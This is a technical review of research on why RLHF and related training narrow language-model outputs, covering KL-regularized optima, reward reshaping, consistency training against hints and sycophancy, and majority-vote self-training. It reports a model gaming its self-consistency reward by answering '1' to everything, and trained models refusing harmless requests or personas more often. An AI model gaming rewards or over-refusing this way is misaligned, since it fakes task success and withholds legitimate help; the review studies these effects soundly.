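GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that narrow answers usually come from the target distribution, π*, rather than from poor training, such as too little exploration or an algorithm that gets stuck. Maximizing the objective is the same as matching π*, so if π* puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a model trained perfectly with unlimited computing power will too.

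They identify two common settings that produce a narrow target. One is a weak penalty with slightly different rewards. At β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10^43 times as likely as another that the reference model considered equally good. The other is giving all correct answers the same reward, which is standard in mathematics, where a program gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. A correct answer that the reference model rarely gives then stays rare relative to the other correct answers, however small β is.

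In the second setting, calling the target collapsed can be an overstatement. If the reference model splits its correct answers 90/10, the optimum also splits them 90/10, so it is lopsided but no more so than the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. They rewarded both numbers equally, provided the answer was correctly formatted. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number. In most runs that number was 1, which the original model already favored. The equal-reward formula explains why training did not make the rarer number more common, but not why that number nearly disappeared.

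The path of training can explain the rest. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 45% and 5% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. If each answer has one adjustable score and there is no KL penalty, plain gradient ascent raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one's lead grows. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct ones has grown from 9:1 to about 80:1, even though any other split between them would have earned the same reward. The leading answer has a similar advantage in Hwang and Hwang's majority-vote analysis, but here the reward depends only on correctness. Random sampling can also lead a run to favor the less common answer, which would explain the runs that settled on 2.

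*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero to study this kind of collapse without the reference model's effect. It also cites an analysis in which training with a KL penalty amplified the original imbalance among correct answers. A penalty strong enough to hold the model at its 90/10 optimum would prevent that amplification, but developers often choose weak penalties.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. Its fix is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This increases the reward for rare successes, and the model ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their original rewards.

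### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the trained model's answers. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes large if the trained model gives any of them very little probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual intuition that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", concentrating probability on one cluster of good answers, while forward KL spreads it over all of them.

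GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from a different situation. If one fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL picks a peak and forward KL stretches across both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so either divergence can lead it to a good match. In RLHF, the choice of penalty instead changes the target. With forward KL, the optimum is

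π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)],

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards still keep the reference model's ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, amount to minimizing a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so there is no reason to expect it to cover all the good answers.

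When rewards are unequal, the choice of divergence matters more than their summary suggests. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, forward KL turns a 60/40 preference into 89/11 at β = 0.1 and 99/1 at β = 0.01. Reverse KL turns it into 98/2 and practically 100/0. As β falls, the minority answer's probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. This lends some support to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to preserve diversity. But Xiao and colleagues show that the starting probabilities still affect the result for a broad family of divergences.

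### Changing the reward to change the target

Since the formula gives the odds between any two answers, developers can also work backward from the odds they want. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They set a threshold for a good answer and choose as the anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every answer y above it receives

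r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. For example, if two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, the reference model produces them 90% and 10% of the time, and β is 0.1, then the bonus raises the rarer answer's reward to 1.22. The optimal policy then produces each answer half the time. The change takes about two lines of code and needs no separate measure of diversity.

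On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs produced models that gave both numbers about equally often in the correct format. In a harder test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each open-ended question in a set and counted how many were meaningfully distinct. The original model averaged 4.01 distinct answers per question. Training with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms gave averages of 3.96 and 3.88, while MARA gave 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the gain with forward KL looks substantial. MARA also earned higher scores from a second reward model not used in training.

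Diversity of meaning did not recover on every measure. The average distance between embeddings of the answers was 0.220 for the original model, 0.193 and 0.192 for the standard algorithms, and 0.186 and 0.193 for the two versions of MARA. One possible reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of whole responses, and a response can be unlikely just because of its wording. If one answer has nine good wordings and another has one, giving each wording equal probability splits the probability 90/10 between the answers.

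In drug discovery, where chemists want many different promising molecules, MARA's gains were small. Given 10,000 evaluations, it found an average of 6,834 high-reward molecules on one task, while the established method found 6,569. The two did about equally well on broader measures of structural variety.

MARA suits tasks with several valid answers better than questions where it is uncertain which single answer is correct. It gives every answer above its threshold the same probability, so a 60/40 preference for answer A over answer B becomes 50/50 if both pass and close to 100/0 if only A does. Like the exploration terms in the previous section, MARA can preserve variety without preserving the degree of uncertainty.

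### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao and colleagues aim for a different target. They want the model to give answers in the proportions that the reward model implies, so that a 60/40 preference produces a 60/40 model. They call this preference matching:

π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′)

Standard RLHF meets this condition only when β = 1 and the reference model assigns every answer the same probability. Only one cell in the table above preserves the 60/40 preference. With a reference model that favors one answer 99 to 1, RLHF at β = 1 still gives that answer 99% of the time when raters are evenly split. In the extreme case, minority preferences practically disappear, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. This can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

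To find a penalty that does match preferences, they let each answer's regularizer R depend on that answer's probability π. At an optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. Preference matching requires r to equal ln π plus a constant, and substituting this gives R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so the objective that matches preferences is the reward plus the entropy, with the entropy given a weight of exactly 1. A weight of 0.1 would bring back the 98/2 split.

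In practice, a model trained with the pure version drifts toward nonsense, because it is rewarded for entropy and nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way produced unreadable text. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

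At β = 1, this conditional version reduced the KL divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model. The match was still far from exact. The Llama model's responses also became more than twice as long, and their reported entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under standard RLHF. Matching preferences between pairs of responses therefore does not guarantee more varied text.

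At lower β, they divide the reward by β before computing the preferences that the model should match, arguing that the rescaled reward may be closer to the true one. A perfect score at β = 0.1 would then mean matching a 98/2 preference for a pair that the original reward model put at 60/40.

Xiao and colleagues offer evidence that collapse happens in practice. They sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference model often favored one of the two almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were more spread out. They suggest differences in length as a cause, since a longer response's probability is the product of more token probabilities. But a long response can be unlikely even when the opinion in it is common, because the same opinion can be worded in many other ways. Showing that a minority view has disappeared would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses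 that express it.

Xiao and colleagues limit preference matching to questions of taste or opinion. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer to a factual question, a model that matched them would give a wrong answer 40% of the time.

### A taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) look for a cause of the narrowing in raters' preferences. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters favor conventional text among equally good responses, the reward model learns this preference, and training makes the language model's answers more conventional.

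*Verbalized Sampling* writes the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y),

plus a noise term that cancels out. The probability that a base model gives to a response measures how typical it is, and α measures how much raters care about typicality. Inserting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α sharpens the reference distribution. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and two equally good answers that started with a 90/10 split end up at about 99/1, because the odds go from 9:1 to 81:1. When a prompt has many good answers, as with jokes, the preference for familiar text acts as a tiebreaker.

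Zhang and colleagues estimated α using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Responses to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to receive higher helpfulness scores. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response's chance of being rated the more helpful of the pair rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its relative typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. Across four preference datasets, five base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs.

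These results show that typicality predicts preference, but not that raters like typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. The comparison across datasets doesn't control for quality. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets, so that dataset's result cannot come directly from human psychology.

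The size of the effect on a trained model is also uncertain. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057. The exponent γ is then 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 6.7 at β = 0.001. Typicality bias could be a minor influence or a dominant one, depending on the length of the responses and the strength of the penalty.

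### Getting variety back with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask a model for several responses with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for a joke, it gives one particular joke, but the most typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities contains several different ones.

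They tested this on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task from models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity of the responses' embeddings. Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones. Quality scores from a judge model fell by about one to three points out of 100.

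Much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling comes from asking for a list. Requesting five responses without probabilities gave 18.3% for poems, 29.6% for stories and 58.8% for jokes, or roughly 60% to 90% of the full gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, a version of it covered 87% of the possible answers for GPT-4o, compared with 93% for the plain request. Human judges did find stories more varied when the prompt asked for probabilities, rating their variety 3.06 out of 4, against 2.76 for a plain list and 2.74 for single requests.

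A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model must have kept its ability to produce the recovered jokes and plots after preference training, which had only suppressed them under the ordinary prompt. The evidence for this is good, but the new prompt recovered only 66.8% of the base model's diversity by Zhang and colleagues' measure.

Recovering alternatives does not restore calibration either. Repeating a joke would violate a request for five different ones, so even a model that gives one joke 99% of the time may write four others. For the uncertain date, such a prompt might elicit both A and B. It would show how doubtful the date is only if the model's stated probabilities were accurate, which a diversity score does not test. Someone who asks the question in the ordinary way still gets A 98% of the time.

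### Comparing the explanations

If raters had no special liking for familiar text, α would be zero and typicality bias would add no narrowing, but other sources would remain. The RLHF optimum would still turn a 60/40 preference into 98/2 at β = 0.1, and it would still pass on the reference model's imbalances.

Zhang and colleagues are also right that, conversely, biased preferences would narrow answers even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization. At β = 1, where RLHF does not sharpen a stated preference, an α of 0.57 would still turn a 90/10 split between equally good one-token answers into 97/3.

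In the experiment with 1 and 2, a program rather than human raters checked the answers, so typicality bias could not have entered through the reward. Almost every ordinary run still collapsed. The bias is therefore not necessary for collapse, though it may matter a great deal in chat training, where rewards come from human preferences.

Both explanations can be true of the same model, because typicality bias concerns what the reward contains and the RLHF formula describes what training does with that reward. Researchers could separate their effects by training one model on the ordinary reward and another on the same reward with the typicality component subtracted, holding β fixed. Any narrowing that remained in the second model would have to come from something other than typicality bias.

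These explanations also apply to direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without reinforcement learning but aims for the same optimum as RLHF. None of them predicts that answers will narrow during supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training and has no reward to divide by β and no raters comparing responses. For that stage, *Verbalized Sampling* points to other causes, including overfitting to the example responses and rigid chat templates. Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can show how much of the narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning.

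## Training experiments on paraphrases and framings

Preference training narrows a model's answers as a side effect, whereas consistency training directly targets agreement between them. Researchers reword a question or add a hint, then train the model to answer as it would have without the change. Their experiments show how far training moves models in practice toward the optima predicted algebraically.

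### The model that answered "Yes" to everything

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. They tested it on 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The answer to half of the questions was "Yes". Rewording changed the model's answer to 14.6% of the questions. On one X-ray, the model strongly favored "Yes" for "Is there pleural effusion?" and slightly favored "No" for "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing.

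They first trained for agreement alone. If p is the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" under the original wording, and p′ is the same under the paraphrase, the loss was the symmetric KL divergence:

L_consistency = ½ [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)]

Within one pass through the training data, the model was answering "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy had fallen to chance. This constant solution makes the loss almost zero.

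Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a term for the correct answer, y:

L_accuracy = −ln p(y) − ln p′(y)

They minimized L_consistency + λL_accuracy, with λ = 1. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 99% on every question still has a consistency loss of zero, but its accuracy loss is 9.2 on each question whose answer is "No". If half the answers are "No", a model that ignores the question does best by giving each answer a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 1.39. A calibrated model that is 84% confident averages 0.88, so giving the same response to every question is no longer optimal. However, the accuracy term requires correct labels.

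After training on 500 pairs of questions, the model changed its answer on 4.4% of the test questions. Its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in consistency partly carried over to a Spanish collection of X-rays, where the rate of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

When a model answers "Yes" to one wording and "No" to another, one of the answers must be wrong, so a flip is a useful warning. Training cut the flips from 23 to 7, but wrong answers rose from 25 to 28. At least 21 of those 28 errors therefore occur under both wordings, and a radiologist who checks an answer by rephrasing the question will not catch them. Before training, rephrasing could have exposed as many as 23 of the 25 errors.

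Consistency scores do not measure this loss. In *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) define consistency as the chance that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong, so repeated errors raise the score. They designed the measure to complement accuracy, which alone does not show how much a model's errors depend on wording.

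Sadanandan and Behzadan also traced part of the pleural effusion flip to one internal feature. In a test on another image, this feature was active when a question asked whether a condition was present and inactive when a question asked to rule it out. These questions need opposite answers, so the model should stay sensitive to the difference, but Sadanandan and Behzadan report no test of whether it did.

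### Agreement across prompts

The constant solution was already a known problem for language models. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained T0, an early instruction-following model, to give matching answers when different prompts posed the same task. In their method, swarm distillation, the model's answer under one prompt becomes the training target under another:

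L = −E[ln p(ŷ | prompt j)], with ŷ drawn from the model's answers under prompt i

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) notes that its loss pulls the model's outputs on different prompts toward their average, because the output on each prompt serves as a target for the others. This loss does not favor certainty, but the method also uses the majority answer across prompts as a training label, which does favor certainty.

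Zhou and colleagues guarded against collapse in three ways. They applied a stop-gradient to the targets, as SimSiam does for images. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. Some runs still collapsed, so they also chose which checkpoint to keep by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often the model gives the same answer to two prompts, and Pₑ is how often the answers would match if they were drawn at random in their overall proportions. If a model answers "Yes" 99% of the time regardless of the question, its answers to two prompts match 98% of the time, but Pₑ is also 98%, so kappa is zero.

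With these guards, accuracy rose on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 64.6% to 75.2%. A control model trained on its own answers to the same prompt reached only 64.9%, so the gain came from agreement across prompts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending to a passage, training on answers to the same prompt accounted for 4.7 points of the 6.4-point gain.

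Kappa was an unreliable guide to accuracy. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%, because using kappa to select a checkpoint had led to a bad choice. On one reasoning dataset, kappa fell from 0.22 to 0.15 while accuracy rose by almost four points. Kappa also depends only on which label the model ranks highest, so it can't be used to detect growing overconfidence.

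### Paraphrasing as part of the reasoning

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to check their own consistency. Each training example contained a question and a paraphrase. The model's instructions were to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and verify that it would choose the same option.

Choi measured accuracy on three wordings of each question, with the options in eight different orders, and used the standard deviation across the wordings to measure consistency. On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, only Qwen improved in both respects. Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent, with its average standard deviation falling from 26 to 20 points, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent. Before training, Mistral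 was already more consistent than Llama, although it answered only 34.4% of the questions correctly.

Part of Llama's gain in consistency may come from how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark keeps only those on which the original Llama-3.1-8B was fully reliable under some wordings but not others. Any fine-tuning that changed where the model made errors would probably make it look more consistent on those questions. Choi reports no control model with a different kind of fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the training method itself. The selection did not use Qwen's answers, so Qwen's gains are better evidence that the method improves consistency.

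### Training a model to ignore a hint

A hint is harder to handle than a paraphrase, because it adds something to the question. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of fine-tuning a model to give the same answer with a hint as it gives without one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues explain the method with the clean prompt "What is 2+2?", which the model answers with "4". The wrapped prompt adds that a math expert usually answers 5, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give its saved response, "4", anyway. The method uses the usual fine-tuning loss, −Σ ln p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where the y's are the tokens of the saved response. Because this target is fixed, a model that gave every question the same answer would have a high loss.

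Chua and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, using 10,000 prompts in which the user suggested an answer. They sampled the saved responses at temperature 1, which in theory preserves the model's uncertainty. They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with a hint than without one. For the kind of hint used in training, this effect fell from 23 percentage points to 3 on new tasks. It fell to 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts.

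The training also helped with eight kinds of bias that it had not covered, reducing their average effect from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. When the user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, the original model changed its answer 50% of the time and the trained model 17%. But the order of two options affected the model's answers as much as before, and answers varied slightly more across paraphrases, with entropy rising from 1.01 bits to 1.10. The control's entropy was also 1.10, so the increase probably came from fine-tuning in general.

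Accuracy on clean prompts was 61.5%, compared with 62.9% for the original model and 61.1% for the control. Accuracy fell more clearly, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. The model needs to use the user's error in those tasks, so the drop suggests that training taught it to disregard too much.

### Matching internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that trains on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading a prompt. Activation consistency training uses the same clean and wrapped prompts but no saved response. Its loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

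L = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers all layers and the closing text that both prompts share, so it excludes the hint.

If this loss reached zero, the model would begin its answer from the same state with or without the hint, so the probabilities of the first token would also match. For example, a 70/30 split without the hint would still be 70/30 with it. The hint could still influence later tokens, because the model can attend to it while writing.

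Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on five Google models. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. They also measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, when the user suggested no answer.

| Model | Avoids suggested error: before | After output training | After activation training | MMLU: before | After output training | After activation training |
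|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The four Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points with either method and lost little or no accuracy. Gemini started out more resistant, gained less, and lost one to three points on MMLU. The source of the saved responses mattered much more. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU score fell to 66.4%.

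Irpan and colleagues found that the two methods change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even though the answers became more alike. After reading some of Gemini's refusals, they suggested that training on specific tokens might make responses less varied, but they did not measure this.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets. The first is the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier token. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, between the attention patterns on the two prompts. The second is the state of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. Here the loss is the cosine distance between the states on the two prompts.

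On average across five models, matching attention removed 98% of the effect of hints on new sycophancy prompts, and matching MLP states removed 81%. Both did substantially better than training on outputs. Scores on samples of MMLU and a conversation benchmark hardly changed.

Matching internal states worked badly when the problem developed over a conversation. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject a model's answers for 20 turns without giving a reason, a pattern that makes some Gemma models write increasingly distressed replies. Training on calm responses nearly eliminated the distress, but all three methods that match internal states made it worse.

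A long list of harmless facts about a historical figure can lead a model to speak as that person. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to disregard such facts about Hitler, then tested it with 44 personas, including benign cultural figures. After training on outputs or MLP states, the model stopped adopting any of them. This helps with harmful personas, but it also blocks benign ones that a user might want.

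Researchers have also used these methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into fulfilling harmful requests. The methods usually help, but some trained models refuse harmless requests more often.

### Grading the model's own attempts

Fine-tuning on saved responses teaches a model to reproduce text that someone collected before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the wrapped prompt itself at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt and grades each token of the answer:

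δₜ = ln π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − ln π_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Training lowers the average of this difference over the model's own answers, which is the reverse KL divergence. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities on the wrapped prompt equal the teacher's on the clean one. Because the teacher never changes, the model cannot lower the loss by moving toward the same answer for every prompt.

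The original versions of three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time overall. Fine-tuning on saved responses reduced this to 11.2%, and the on-policy method reduced it to 8.1%. Accuracy without a hint barely changed. On three general benchmarks, fine-tuning lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy version's scores stayed within about 7 points of the original's.

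The two training methods differ in how they affect the model's certainty, as well as in whose answers it trains on. Han and colleagues generated one saved response per question at temperature 0 and reused it with every hint for that question. Training on these responses pushes the model toward certainty, while the on-policy loss trains it to match the teacher's full probabilities. The on-policy model should therefore keep more of its uncertainty, but Han and colleagues tested all the models at temperature 0, where a 70/30 split and a 99/1 split give the same answer.

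The same loss can also train a model to use relevant information that its prompt leaves out. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt contained a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the student's prompt did not. The student learned to raise such hazards without a reminder. A model learns to supply the extra information when only the teacher's prompt contains it, and to ignore the extra text when only the student's prompt does.

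### What researchers measured

Every study measured accuracy after training, but none measured calibration or how much answers to a single prompt vary.

| Study | Accuracy after training | Calibration | Diversity within a prompt | Response to relevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Higher on 9 of 11 datasets | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chua and colleagues | 62.9% to 61.5% | Not measured | Not measured | Indirect tests only |
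| Irpan and colleagues | MMLU changed by −2.5 to +1.9 points | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Choi | Higher in 5 of 6 comparisons | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | 84.2% to 82.3% | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Han and colleagues | Nearly unchanged without a hint | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured for correct hints |
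| Gautam and colleagues | Nearly unchanged | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

In one indirect test, the model has to repeat a user's mistakes, and in the other, the prompt includes worked examples. Worked examples are relevant context, and they had helped the original GPT-3.5-Turbo on a set of questions about common misconceptions. With them, the original model scored 74%, while Chua and colleagues' trained model and the control both scored 71%, so consistency training did no more harm on this test than ordinary fine-tuning.

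Although the trained model had learned to discount bare suggestions, Chua and colleagues found that a written argument for a wrong answer still swayed it almost as much as before. The effect fell from 67 points to 59. Because all the arguments were for wrong answers, the result does not show whether the model could tell good reasons from bad ones.

### When the hint is right

None of these studies tested whether a trained model still accepts a correct hint. In the main sycophancy tests, every suggestion was wrong, so a model that ignored all suggestions would have done very well. The "Are you sure?" test included only questions the model had first answered correctly, so it never gave the model a good reason to reconsider.

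Outside such tests, a user's suggestion is often evidence about the right answer. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the user suggests the second. If users are right 70% of the time and otherwise choose among the wrong options at random, then by Bayes' rule the second option's probability should rise from 30% to 75%. A consistency loss penalizes that change and trains the model to stay at 30%, which is correct only if users guess at random.

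Chua and colleagues' training data did describe such users, because they picked each suggested answer at random. They wanted the model to learn that suggestions are uninformative, not that they are usually wrong. But a random suggestion is sometimes right when the model's saved answer is wrong. The training target is then the wrong answer, so the method trained the model to reject a valid correction. This happened in roughly 9% of the pairs if each question had four options and the model was right on 63% of the training questions, which is about its accuracy in the later tests.

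Han and colleagues avoided such pairs by making every suggestion wrong in both training and testing. Irpan and colleagues describe their training prompts the same way. The models were therefore never trained to reject a correct suggestion, but they also never saw one they should accept. Some of Han and colleagues' test prompts attributed the wrong answer to "a leading expert", which would normally be a reason to reconsider. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive.

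The missing test would need little new material. Researchers could take questions that a model gets wrong on the clean prompt, have the user suggest the correct answer, and count how often the model switches before and after training. Repeating this with suggestions that cite a reliable source would show whether the model had learned to discount only unsupported opinions or evidence as well.

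## Training experiments that reward the model's own majority answer

A majority-vote reward trains a model to give its own most common answer when it is asked the same question repeatedly, whereas training on paraphrases and hints compares its answers to two versions of a question. In theory, the majority-vote reward removes all variation among the repeated answers. In experiments, mostly on mathematics problems, it first made models more accurate, but their accuracy often collapsed after prolonged training.

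### From voting to training

Self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes a vote on their final answers, began in 2022 as a decoding method. It uses more computing time but doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the vote can still see how close it was.

Self-consistency preference optimization turns the votes into training data. The model generates several solutions to a problem without a known answer. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred response, and a solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on the pair, weighted by the difference in votes divided by the number of solutions. If six of eight solutions give A and two give B, the weight is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The trained model generates the pairs for the next round.

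*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that rewarding a model's own majority answer improved reasoning without human labels. A close vote slows the learning, but the training pair still ranks the majority answer, A, above the minority answer, B, and the data doesn't teach the model to keep giving B a quarter of the time.

Test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (2025) introduced, uses the vote directly as a reward, giving 1 to each solution with the majority answer and 0 to the rest. It trains on the same problems that the model will have to solve, without their answers, and after each update the changed model produces the next vote. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

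Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

With six votes for A and two for B, this score is +0.58 for each A and −1.73 for each B. When all eight solutions agree, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing more from that problem.

The method can raise accuracy substantially. Yu and colleagues applied it to 14,000 competition problems and tested the trained models on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 38.0% to 42.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 19.2% to 30.6% for OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base. Training with the correct answers raised the two models to 51.4% and 39.6%, so training with the majority answer achieved about a third of that gain for the first model and over half for the second.

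*TTRL* also reports that a trained model can become more accurate than the majority vote it learned from. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, the model would end up giving its original majority answers and could do no better than that vote. Some of what it learns on one problem must therefore carry over to others.

### The model that answered 1 to everything

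Self-rewarded training (SRT), another method from 2025, uses the same reward on larger training sets. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with 32 samples per problem. On DAPO, a large collection of difficult competition problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with the correct answers, then suddenly collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model was answering every problem with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. This earned the maximum reward because all 32 samples agreed. A KL penalty in the reward did not prevent the collapse.

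Whether the model collapsed depended on the training data. On MATH-12K, a set of 12,000 easier problems, the same model did about as well throughout the run as it did when trained on correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from a newer family, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH-12K.

SRT's developers tested three safeguards:

- Early stopping. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their correct answers and kept the checkpoint that scored best on them. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
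- Fixed votes. They took all the majority answers from the original model before training, so that the model could not change its own targets. Training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- Easy problems. They trained only on the third of DAPO where the original model was most often right, or where its votes were most lopsided. Neither version collapsed within three passes through the data.

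Yu and colleagues tested two of these safeguards on Qwen3-4B-Base and found small benefits. Average accuracy was 43.1% with fixed votes and 42.8% with easy problems, compared with 42.2% for ordinary majority-vote training.

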